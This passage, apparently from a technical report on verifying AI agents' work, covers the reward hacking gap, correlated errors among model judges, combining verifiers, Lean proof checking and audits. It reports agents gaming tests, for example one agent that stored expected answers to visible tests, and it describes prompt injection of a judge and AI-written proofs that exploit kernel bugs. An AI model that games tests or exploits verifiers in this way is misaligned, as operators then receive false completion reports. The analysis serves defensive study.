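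Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the held-out ones, a difference Zhao and colleagues call the reward hacking gap. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding about passing solutions.

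Deliberate cheating was rare, despite what the name suggests. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a joined table. The gap compares shares of tests passed, so it doesn't estimate α, which would require counting how many wrong programs the visible tests accept.

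Selecting by the score on visible tests can replace good work with worse work. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version only stored the expected answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search procedure chose it for its higher visible score.

More searching didn't reliably close the gap. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small GPU programs, then tested the results in full training workloads. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

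Adding visible tests that combine features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task, where the agent struggled to satisfy all the tests at once. Better tests therefore help most when the agent can do the work but hasn't had feedback on the missing part.

A gap can also appear when people supervise the work closely. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a standard suite of over 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because the suite used during development contained only valid ones.

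## Adding further checks and testing their independence

An operator who doubts one verifier can add another, such as a model judge after a test suite. The safest way to combine them is to accept work only if both pass it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this rule can't raise α, however bad the second verifier is. Any wrong output that passes both must have passed the first, so the second can only remove false accepts, while the number of wrong outputs stays the same. The rule also can't lower β, because the pair still rejects every correct output that the first verifier rejects.

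If the pipeline accepts work that either verifier passes, α can't fall, because everything that fooled the first verifier still gets through, along with anything that fools only the second. β can't rise, because correct work that the first verifier passes is still accepted. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore allows only the combination that requires every verifier to pass the work. This requirement also limits the damage from prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate a model. An agent's output might cause the judge to pass it, but that won't get it past the test suite, so at worst, manipulating the judge can stall the run.

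Adding a verifier can raise the share of accepted work that is wrong, which the theorem doesn't cover. The shop's verifier accepted 88 correct refunds and 4 wrong ones. Suppose the shop adds a judge that rejects half of the correct refunds and none of the wrong ones. The pair accepts 44 correct refunds and 4 wrong ones, so α is still 40%, but the share of accepted refunds that are wrong rises from 4.3% to 8.3%. A second verifier reduces that share only if, among the outputs that pass the first, it rejects a larger fraction of the wrong ones than of the correct ones.

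### How much a second verifier helps

The pair's α is the first verifier's α multiplied by the share of its false accepts that the second also passes. If both verifiers have an α of 10% and their errors are independent, the second passes 10% of the first's false accepts, and the pair's α is 1%. If the second instead passes 60% of them, the pair's α is 6%. The table also assumes that each verifier has a β of 5% and that their false rejects are independent.

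| Rule | α, independent errors | α, shared errors | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Both must pass | 1% | 6% | 9.75% |
| Either may pass | 19% | 14% | 0.25% |

With shared errors, requiring both to pass removes less than half of the false accepts while nearly doubling β.

Errors can overlap even if neither verifier influences the other, because some faults are harder to spot. Suppose half of the wrong outputs contain obvious faults, which each verifier passes 1% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which each passes 19% of the time. Each verifier's overall α is 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the pair passes 1.8% of wrong outputs, nearly twice the 1% that multiplying the overall rates gives.

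A tester can avoid assuming independence by treating the pair as a single verifier and running both on the same wrong outputs. Supporting a joint α of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 wrong outputs, none of which pass both verifiers. Supporting an α of at most 10% for each verifier separately takes only 29 wrong outputs, none of which pass, but multiplying the two bounds to get 1% assumes the verifiers are independent.

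### Mistakes that language models share

The 60% in the example is realistic for some of the best model judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At those error rates, this means that when one judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

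Using judges from different providers didn't make their errors independent. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. On RewardBench, adjusting for how difficult the pairs were for a group of weaker models barely changed the frontier judges' correlation.

Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

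n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Their main panel of ten judges, five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.4. The equivalent number of judges measures the statistical information in the votes, not the accuracy of a majority vote. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges.

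Even unanimous agreement can be misleading. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine models agreed on 319, and their answer matched the human majority on 90.9% of these. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Two-thirds of the items had medium or high human disagreement, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

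Larger surveys of multiple-choice answers also show shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. (This isn't the 60% in the example above, which is the chance that the second verifier errs when the first does.) More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for who developed each model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

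None of these studies tested judges on agents' finished work, so the correlations they found can't be used to calculate a pipeline's α. Those correlations are still a good reason not to assume independence.

### Judges of their own work

Shared errors should be most common when the judge and the agent are the same model. Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without favouritism, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

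Some judges seem to favour their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges of medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even with authorship hidden. This held even for the Qwen model, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

However, a judge may also accept its own wrong answer because it can't assess a question it got wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated this explanation from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge preferred the two wrong answers equally often, self-preference couldn't be the cause. After this adjustment, only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

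Hiding an answer's author from the judge or switching to another model as judge might reduce favouritism, but neither helps if the judge still can't answer the question. In that case the judge needs better evidence, such as the result of running the code.

### When more votes accept more wrong work

The conjunction theorem doesn't cover majority votes, because a majority can pass work that some judges reject. In October 2026, Iyengar showed that adding votes can increase how often wrong answers are accepted. Each vote came from a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight.

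A majority vote amplifies whatever opinion most of the pool holds. If 70% of judges would pass a particular wrong answer, one judge picked at random passes it 70% of the time, and a majority vote of nine passes it 90% of the time. If 30% would pass it, the majority vote passes it 10% of the time. The overall effect depends on how many wrong answers most of the judges would pass.

| Answers accepted | One vote | Nine votes |
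|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| MATH-500, correct | 93.1% | 95.5% |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Nine votes raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% in relative terms and of correct answers by 2.6%. On the science questions in GPQA, however, the extra votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%.

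Iyengar proves that, for a given task and unlimited attempts, extra votes raise the share of accepted work that is wrong exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. On MATH-500, the extra votes did little harm but brought no benefit. Averaged over tasks, the share of accepted answers that were correct hardly changed.

Requiring all nine votes to be favourable would prevent α from rising, but it would also reject many correct answers. Iyengar's model treats repeated votes on an answer as independent once the share of judges who would pass it is known. Under that assumption, a wrong answer that 70% of judges would pass has a 4% chance of getting all nine votes, while a correct answer that 93% would pass has only a 52% chance.

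### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification, and the system uses the majority output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-launch decision program without communicating with one another. The two researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs, and several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

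Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the original 200-case entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of these failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

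Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority of three failed on 131. If failures had been independent, the average for three programs would have been less than one, so multiplying the individual failure rates would have underestimated the failures by a factor of more than 100.

The same can happen when a model writes both the work and its tests. If it misses an edge case, its code may mishandle that case and its tests may not cover it. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring this by having one model create faulty work, then comparing how much of it passes gates written by that model with how much passes gates written by another. They haven't yet run the experiment.

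### Separate access, separate information and independent errors

Developers often call a verifier "independent" because the agent can't alter it. Separate write access stops the agent from editing tests or forging a verdict, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' proof about "done" requires only this separation. But the verifier can still make the same mistake as the agent.

A verifier has separate information when it uses evidence that the agent didn't rely on or that another verifier didn't read. A database query can reveal a missing refund that two judges reading the same transcript would both overlook. A second party with its own view of the state may also discourage false claims, which is one possible reason only 3% of failed telecom runs in Advani's study ended in a false success.

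Two verifiers' errors are statistically independent if knowing that one has passed a wrong output doesn't change the chance that the other passes it. Separate access and separate information don't guarantee this. A database check and a transcript judge read different evidence, but if the specification names the wrong customer, both may mark a refund to that customer as correct. Developers can enforce separate access and choose separate sources of information, but they can only find out how much the errors overlap by testing the verifiers on the same wrong outputs.

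### Limiting false alarms during a run

Some verifiers score an agent's work after every step so that the pipeline can stop a failing run early. Each extra check is another chance to stop a good run by mistake. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of such a mistake at any point in the run.

After each step, the method uses earlier runs with known outcomes to estimate how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run, divided by how likely they would be in a successful one. To set a threshold for this ratio, it records the highest ratio reached by each run in a separate group of successful runs, then picks a value that only a small share of successful runs should ever exceed.

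The resulting guarantee limits β (the paper calls this limit α). It doesn't limit false completions, since a method that never stopped a run would have no false alarms but would miss every failure. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%, E-valuator stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones, leaving 22% of failures undetected.

Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can swap the roles of success and failure to limit missed failures instead. The threshold must then be set using failed runs. Under the paper's formula and its usual settings, a 1% limit would require at least 765 failed runs. An agent that fails 5% of its tasks would need about 15,300 labelled runs to produce that many. With or without the swap, the guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the labelled ones.

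### Accumulating evidence until a claim is acceptable

A different sequential method does limit false acceptance. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who checks a model's claim one detail at a time. The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q after each passed check, where q is an upper bound on the chance that the check passes a false claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.

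With q at 0.2 and δ at 1%, each pass multiplies the evidence by 5, and the target is 100. Two passes bring the evidence to 25 and three bring it to 125, so three are enough.

The proof starts from the case where the claim is false. The next check then passes with probability at most q. A pass multiplies the evidence by 1/q and a failure reduces it to zero, so the check cannot raise the expected value of the evidence. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises in expectation has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The limit therefore holds even if the person stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

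The method doesn't require independent checks, but the conditions on q are strict:

- The person must fix q before the check, using only what is known by then.
- The bound must hold for false claims after every possible history of earlier checks, however the model answers.
- It must allow for the person's own mistakes.

The second condition rules out using the same α twice for verifiers with shared errors. In the earlier example, the first verifier has a q of 10%, but when it passes a false claim, the second also passes it 60% of the time. The evidence after two passes is 10 × 1.67, or about 17. Using 10% for both verifiers would give 100, and the operator would accept the claim at a stated δ of 1% when the real chance of accepting a false one is 6%.

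To justify a value for q, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc look for tasks whose structure guarantees it. For example, a conference schedule is free of conflicts if it meets every requirement on a complete list. A person who checks one of the J requirements at random will find a violation in a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J, so q is 1 − 1/J. The model can't lower the chance of detection by arguing well, because the person compares the schedule with fixed records.

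If the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes 1 − c(1 − q). With q at 0.2 and c at 90%, the bound rises to 0.28, and reaching a δ of 1% takes four passes instead of three. Each check also adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. With four passes, a true claim is guaranteed to be accepted only 66% of the time (0.9^4), even if the model always answers adequately. Long lists of requirements quickly become impractical, since 100 requirements with the same c and a δ of 5% would take more than 300 passes.

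Nobody has yet measured whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough. The researchers' simulations, which used a model as the verifier and did not apply the evidence rule, show why a measured pass rate is a poor substitute for a justified q. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the false initial answers on GPQA Diamond. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the false initial answers but only 25% of the true ones.

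The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If an agent revises its work after each rejection, every revision starts a new review. With a δ of 1% per review, five reviews of false claims could have up to a 5% chance of at least one false acceptance.

### Auditing accepted work

An operator can also have people check a random sample of the pipeline's accepted work. This directly estimates the share of "done" marks that are wrong, which is different from α, without assuming anything about how the verifiers' errors overlap. If reviewers examine 300 accepted tasks and correctly find none wrong, the upper confidence bound on that share is 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks with none wrong.

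An audit measures false completions but prevents few of them. If 100 of 10,000 accepted tasks are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The operator learns roughly how large the problem is, but about 97 wrong tasks remain marked as done.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of the wrong tasks they see, a clean sample of 300 supports a bound of about 1.25% instead of 1%. The 80% has to be their recognition rate for wrong work that the verifiers accepted, which is probably harder to recognise than wrong work in general. An operator can estimate this rate by mixing known false accepts into the review queue. Adding some rejected tasks keeps reviewers from knowing the verifiers' verdict in advance.

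The sample must be random, and the agent must not be able to tell which tasks reviewers will check. The operator can sample risky tasks, such as large refunds, more heavily, but must then weight the results to match the full workload.

### Pairing a fallible check with a possibly perfect one

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) found a case where multiplying two probabilities is justified even though failures may be correlated. They considered safety systems with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant. One channel is complex and sometimes fails, while the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults.

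To apply the argument to verifiers, suppose a test suite has an α of 10% and a simple second check must also pass. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the second check has any flaw that could let wrong work through. If it has none, the pair never accepts wrong work, and otherwise the second check at worst passes every wrong output that the test suite accepts. The probability that the pair accepts a random wrong output is therefore at most 10% × 5%, or 0.5%.

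Whether the second check has a flaw doesn't vary from one output to the next. Given the two probabilities, the test suite's failure on a random output is therefore independent of whether the second check has a flaw. Multiplying two values of α, however, assumes that the verifiers err independently on each output, and the evidence on shared errors undermines that assumption.

There is a 95% chance that the pipeline's α is zero and a 5% chance that it is as high as 10%. Every task uses the same check, so running more tasks won't average these possibilities out, and the 0.5% doesn't predict the pipeline's long-run failure rate.

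Littlewood and Rushby also recognise that doubts about the two channels may be linked. Suppose the 5% is the chance that the developers misread the goal, and that the test suite passes 60% of wrong work when they do. The bound is then 3% (5% × 60%), six times the original 0.5%, even if the test suite's α averages 10% across both cases.

The simple check must also verify the whole goal without error, and even an accurate byte count of a transferred file does not do that. Simplicity alone does not justify assuming a 5% chance of a flaw, since Bhardwaj and colleagues' hand-written gates passed 14 of 60 new faults even after repair. A proof checker is a stronger candidate, provided the theorem it checks expresses what the user wanted.

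## What formal proof settles and what it leaves open

A formal proof is one that software has checked, step by step, against the rules of logic and a short list of starting assumptions called axioms. When a proof checker serves as the verifier, α is very close to zero, but only for the question of whether a statement follows from the axioms. To know whether a task is done, an operator also has to check whether the statement expresses the user's goal.

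### How a small kernel checks a large proof

Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, has two main parts. A large outer layer translates what a person or a model writes into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

A number is even if it is twice some whole number. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author starts from a = 2i and b = 2j and has to supply a whole number whose double is a + b. If the author supplies i + j, the kernel confirms from the laws of arithmetic that 2(i + j) = 2i + 2j. If the author supplies i × j, that step fails and the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing the author's explanation is.

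The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so readers need to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. This matters most when a proof is too long for people to check. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99% sure" of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took about 20 person-years. Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written in 11 days.

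Kernels are programs and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

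The false proof had also passed an outdated version of nanoda, a kernel that a different programmer wrote in another language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Separately written kernels should rarely fail on the same proof by accident, but a model searching for weaknesses can combine their bugs. De Moura still recommends checking with several kernels, provided they are all up to date.

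Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. As de Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), a bug in the compiler or in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error. The developers therefore added a version written in Rust, which is unlikely to share such a bug.

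An author can also make a proof depend on more than the kernel, because Lean allows some steps to rely on the result of running compiled code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) uses a faulty text-handling function to derive a contradiction this way, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel worked as designed. Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler, so a gate can catch this trick by rejecting any proof with an unexpected axiom.

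Lean's developers advise treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and checking them with Comparator. Someone other than the prover writes the formal statement in a separate file, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. An operator can treat a theorem as proved if it passes this check and several current kernels accept the proof.

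### Answers that come with evidence

A proof that a program works for every input can take a great deal of work, and an agent built on a language model has no such proof. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed using a separate program to check the answer for each particular input instead. A 2011 survey by Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues describes certifying algorithms, which make this check easier by returning evidence along with the answer.

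Suppose someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 91 and 65, the largest whole number that divides both. A certifying algorithm returns 13 together with the numbers 3 and −4. The checker confirms two things:

- 13 divides both 91 and 65.
- 3 × 91 − 4 × 65 = 273 − 260 = 13.

The division shows that 13 is a common divisor. Any other common divisor must also divide 3 × 91 − 4 × 65, which is 13, so none can be larger. The check doesn't depend on how the algorithm found these numbers, so an unreliable agent could supply them. If the agent gets the answer right but the evidence wrong, the checker rejects the answer, which raises β but not α.

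Without the equation, the checker would accept an agent that always answered 1, because 1 divides every whole number. Many verifiers similarly confirm that an answer meets a condition but don't confirm that it is the best answer or that the agent has found every answer.

### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose an agent has to write a sorting program and prove it correct, but the formal specification requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The kernel will correctly accept a proof of this. The table adds requirements one at a time and shows a wrong output that still passes when the input is 3, 1, 3.

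| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The numbers are in ascending order | an empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input occurs in the output | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each number occurs as often in the output as in the input | none |

Only the last requirement forces the correct answer, 1, 3, 3. It would still be too weak for a user who wants customer records sorted by date, with records from the same date kept in their original order. The plan-coverage assumption in *Goal-Autopilot* covers this same gap between the proved conditions and the user's goal.

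A specification can also be too strong. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Trying to prove the statement would expose the mistake, because the kernel would reject every attempt.

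Mistakes that weaken a statement are more dangerous, because they usually make it easier to prove. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, rewarding it for accepted proofs encourages weak specifications.

The gap can be very large in verified code generation. In *Verified but Vacuous*, the proof checker accepted nearly every program, but very few had a proof tied to an outside specification. Some of the other programs may well be correct, but their proofs are no evidence that they meet one.

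People also overstate what a correct proof establishes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the website's check of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a Lean user had a machine-checked solution to what seemed to be an open problem. Another user pointed out that it proved only a trivial bound already in the literature, and that the formal statement had the wrong label.

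### When the model differs from the real system

A theorem about software is a theorem about a mathematical model of that software and its surroundings. *btc-verified* (2026) is a formal model of the Bitcoin protocol, in which its developers can prove what follows from the rules as they have written them. They warn that the project is "structurally incapable of giving guarantees" about Bitcoin Core, the software people run, because it can behave differently from the model.

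The file-transfer tasks described earlier show how such a difference could produce a false completion. Suppose a developer proves that an agent's program always submits a valid request for the right file and site. If the formal model of the service treats an accepted request as a completed transfer, the developer can also prove that the file arrives, even though the real service accepts requests before it moves the data.

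Developers can include delays and failures in the model only if they know about them. They also have to test the model against the real system, and these tests have the same sampling limits as any other measurement of a verifier. For a single task, checking the state of the real system afterwards may take less work and be more informative than a proof about a model of it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

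On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that the error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the papers relied on.

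None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals stem from one error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have a 55% chance of falling among those without Lean code. The way the kernel works is a stronger reason to trust the checked theorems. If someone had tried to formalise the faulty argument, the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

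A gate that required a checked proof would also have held back more than half of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If he is right, the gate would have an α close to zero and a high β.

A manuscript's Lean code may not cover its main result. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. Such a paper could contain a sign error in the uncovered part even if everything in its Lean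 file is correct.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any AI-generated Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can largely answer the last three questions, though doing so can take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Answering the first question requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically checked OpenAI's collection against all four questions, although he had no reason to expect it to fail any of them.

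The difficulty of the first question depends on the statement, not on the length of the proof. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. It has about 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but its formal statement takes one line and uses a definition already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. According to Xataka, the answers to Buzzard's questions are all favourable for this proof.

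The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom is harder to assess. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false. The proof is less useful as evidence against mistakes that leave the statement true but weaker than intended.

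A checked theorem can also differ from the paper or announcement that accompanies it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is still formally verified, but the Lean check doesn't cover the argument in the paper.

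The dispute over OpenAI's later result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is about what the theorem means. OpenAI announced the result as a proof of existence that forms part of the prize problem. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes a weak form of existence, which the problem's official description excludes unless other methods establish further properties. A kernel can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every line of the proof.

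### The standard behind a verdict

A verifier can apply its standard accurately even when that standard is the wrong one. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) calls the source of a verifier's standard its anchor and sorts verifiers into six levels by anchor.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules drawn from the task's text or code | The output matches the rules |
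| L2 | An independent fact, such as a known answer or a measurement | The answers given are correct |
| L3 | One property that a program can decide completely | The answers are correct and none is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | The same guarantee throughout that class |
| L5 | Any property at all | No such verifier can exist |

One of Yin's maths problems had two solutions, 0 and 2, but the agent gave only 2. A verifier substituted 2 into the problem and passed the answer because 2 meets the condition. Substituting more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the verifier never received the missing solution. Yin then moved the check from L2 to L3 by having a program solve the equation and compare the full set of solutions, and the answer failed.

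Yin traces every failure in the paper's studies to the anchor. In the main example, an agent divided a maths problem into parts, solved them, checked the results with a program and combined them. The program was correct on all 42 of its own test cases. Yet in three runs on 20 problems, the agent got 16, 15 and 13 right, while the language model on its own got all 20 right each time.

The program often checked the wrong thing. Sometimes the model divided the problem incorrectly, so the program verified answers to the wrong questions. Sometimes the model changed the answer while combining the parts, after the last check. The model could also write the condition for the program to test, and the program then confirmed that a wrong condition was met.

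These failures closely resemble the arithmetic evaluator in Autopilot, where a program that only added two numbers passed every check. But Yin wrote the 42 test cases, classified the failures and used a single family of models, so the claim that the anchor was always at fault needs independent confirmation. The comparison also can't show whether such checks help with harder problems, because the model alone already scored perfectly.

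A verifier's level describes its guarantee, not its error rate. Yin ran a small test of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to screen another model's inputs and outputs. Both screens are at L0, but the input screen blocked every attack and the output screen blocked none. An operator therefore still has to measure α.

A system can have different levels for different claims. If a model writes a theorem and Lean checks its proof, the verdict is L4 for the claim that the theorem is true and L0 for the claim that the theorem answers the user's question. A second model's opinion doesn't raise the L0 rating, because Yin requires an anchor whose errors are unrelated to those of the system under test.

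Yin also distinguishes records of intent from records of effect. A customer's confirmation shows that the agent had permission to issue a refund, while a record in the payment system shows that the agent issued it. A gate that accepts even a genuine confirmation as proof of completion is checking the wrong fact.

### Which agent tasks can be specified in full

Yin argues that a verifier can guarantee completeness only for properties that people can state formally and a program can decide. Fact-checking, medical diagnosis and legal analysis depend on facts about the world that no fixed set of rules covers. For these tasks, a verifier can reach at most L2, where it compares an answer with independent evidence.

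Many agent tasks are a mixture of both.

| Task | What a specification can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of numbers | The whole result | Nothing, if that is all the user wanted |
| Make a timetable | Whether it meets every listed requirement | Whether the list includes everything that matters |
| Issue a refund | Whether the right refund is in the database | Whether an exception to the policy was justified |
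| Fix a bug | Whether the program now has the stated behaviour | What else its users rely on |
| Write a market report | Whether the sums are right and quotations match their sources | Whether it is accurate and covers what matters |

A formal rule can catch unsupported conclusions even if it covers only part of a task. In Yin's fictional medical cases, a model sometimes gave a confident diagnosis without the necessary test results. Yin had a program calculate the Alvarado score, an established 10-point rule for suspected appendicitis, and return a range when information was missing. In one case the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support the model's diagnosis. The program could show that the recorded facts didn't justify the conclusion, but not whether the patient had appendicitis.

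Yin describes a similar division of work in a gate for printed designs. A program measures size, resolution and file format against the printer's requirements and sends questions of appearance to a person. If the program hasn't judged an item, it marks that item as skipped, which doesn't count as a pass. For a market report, an operator could let programs check the sums and quotations and withhold the "done" mark until someone who knows the market has read the report.

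## Writing a claim that the evidence supports

From a claim about false completions, an outsider should be able to learn which tasks the pipeline handled, how often it stopped without finishing, and who judged the work correct. Suppose the shop audits its refund agent's work for October and wants to publish the result. The table lists what the claim must state, with the shop's entries.

| What to state | The shop's entry |
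|---|---|
| Tasks | All 4,000 refund requests received in October |
| Versions | One agent model, prompt, verifier and refund policy, unchanged all month |
| Attempts | Up to three per request |
| Reference check | Two reviewers working separately from the payment records, without seeing the verifier's verdict |
| Count | 0 wrong in a random sample of 300 from the 3,500 requests marked "done" |
| Upper confidence bound | 1% of requests marked "done", at 95% confidence |
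| False rejects | 38 correct refunds in a random sample of 100 stalls, or about 5% of all correct refunds |
| Stalls | 500 of 4,000 requests (12.5%) |

A count of zero in 300 is compatible with about 35 wrong refunds among the 3,500 marked "done". The other 62 stalls in the sample were wrong, which implies about 310 wrong outputs among all 500 stalls. If the verifier had also passed 35 wrong refunds, it would have passed 35 of 345 wrong outputs, and α would be about 10%. The shop can therefore say that at most 1% of its "done" marks are wrong, but not that its verifier passes at most 1% of wrong refunds.

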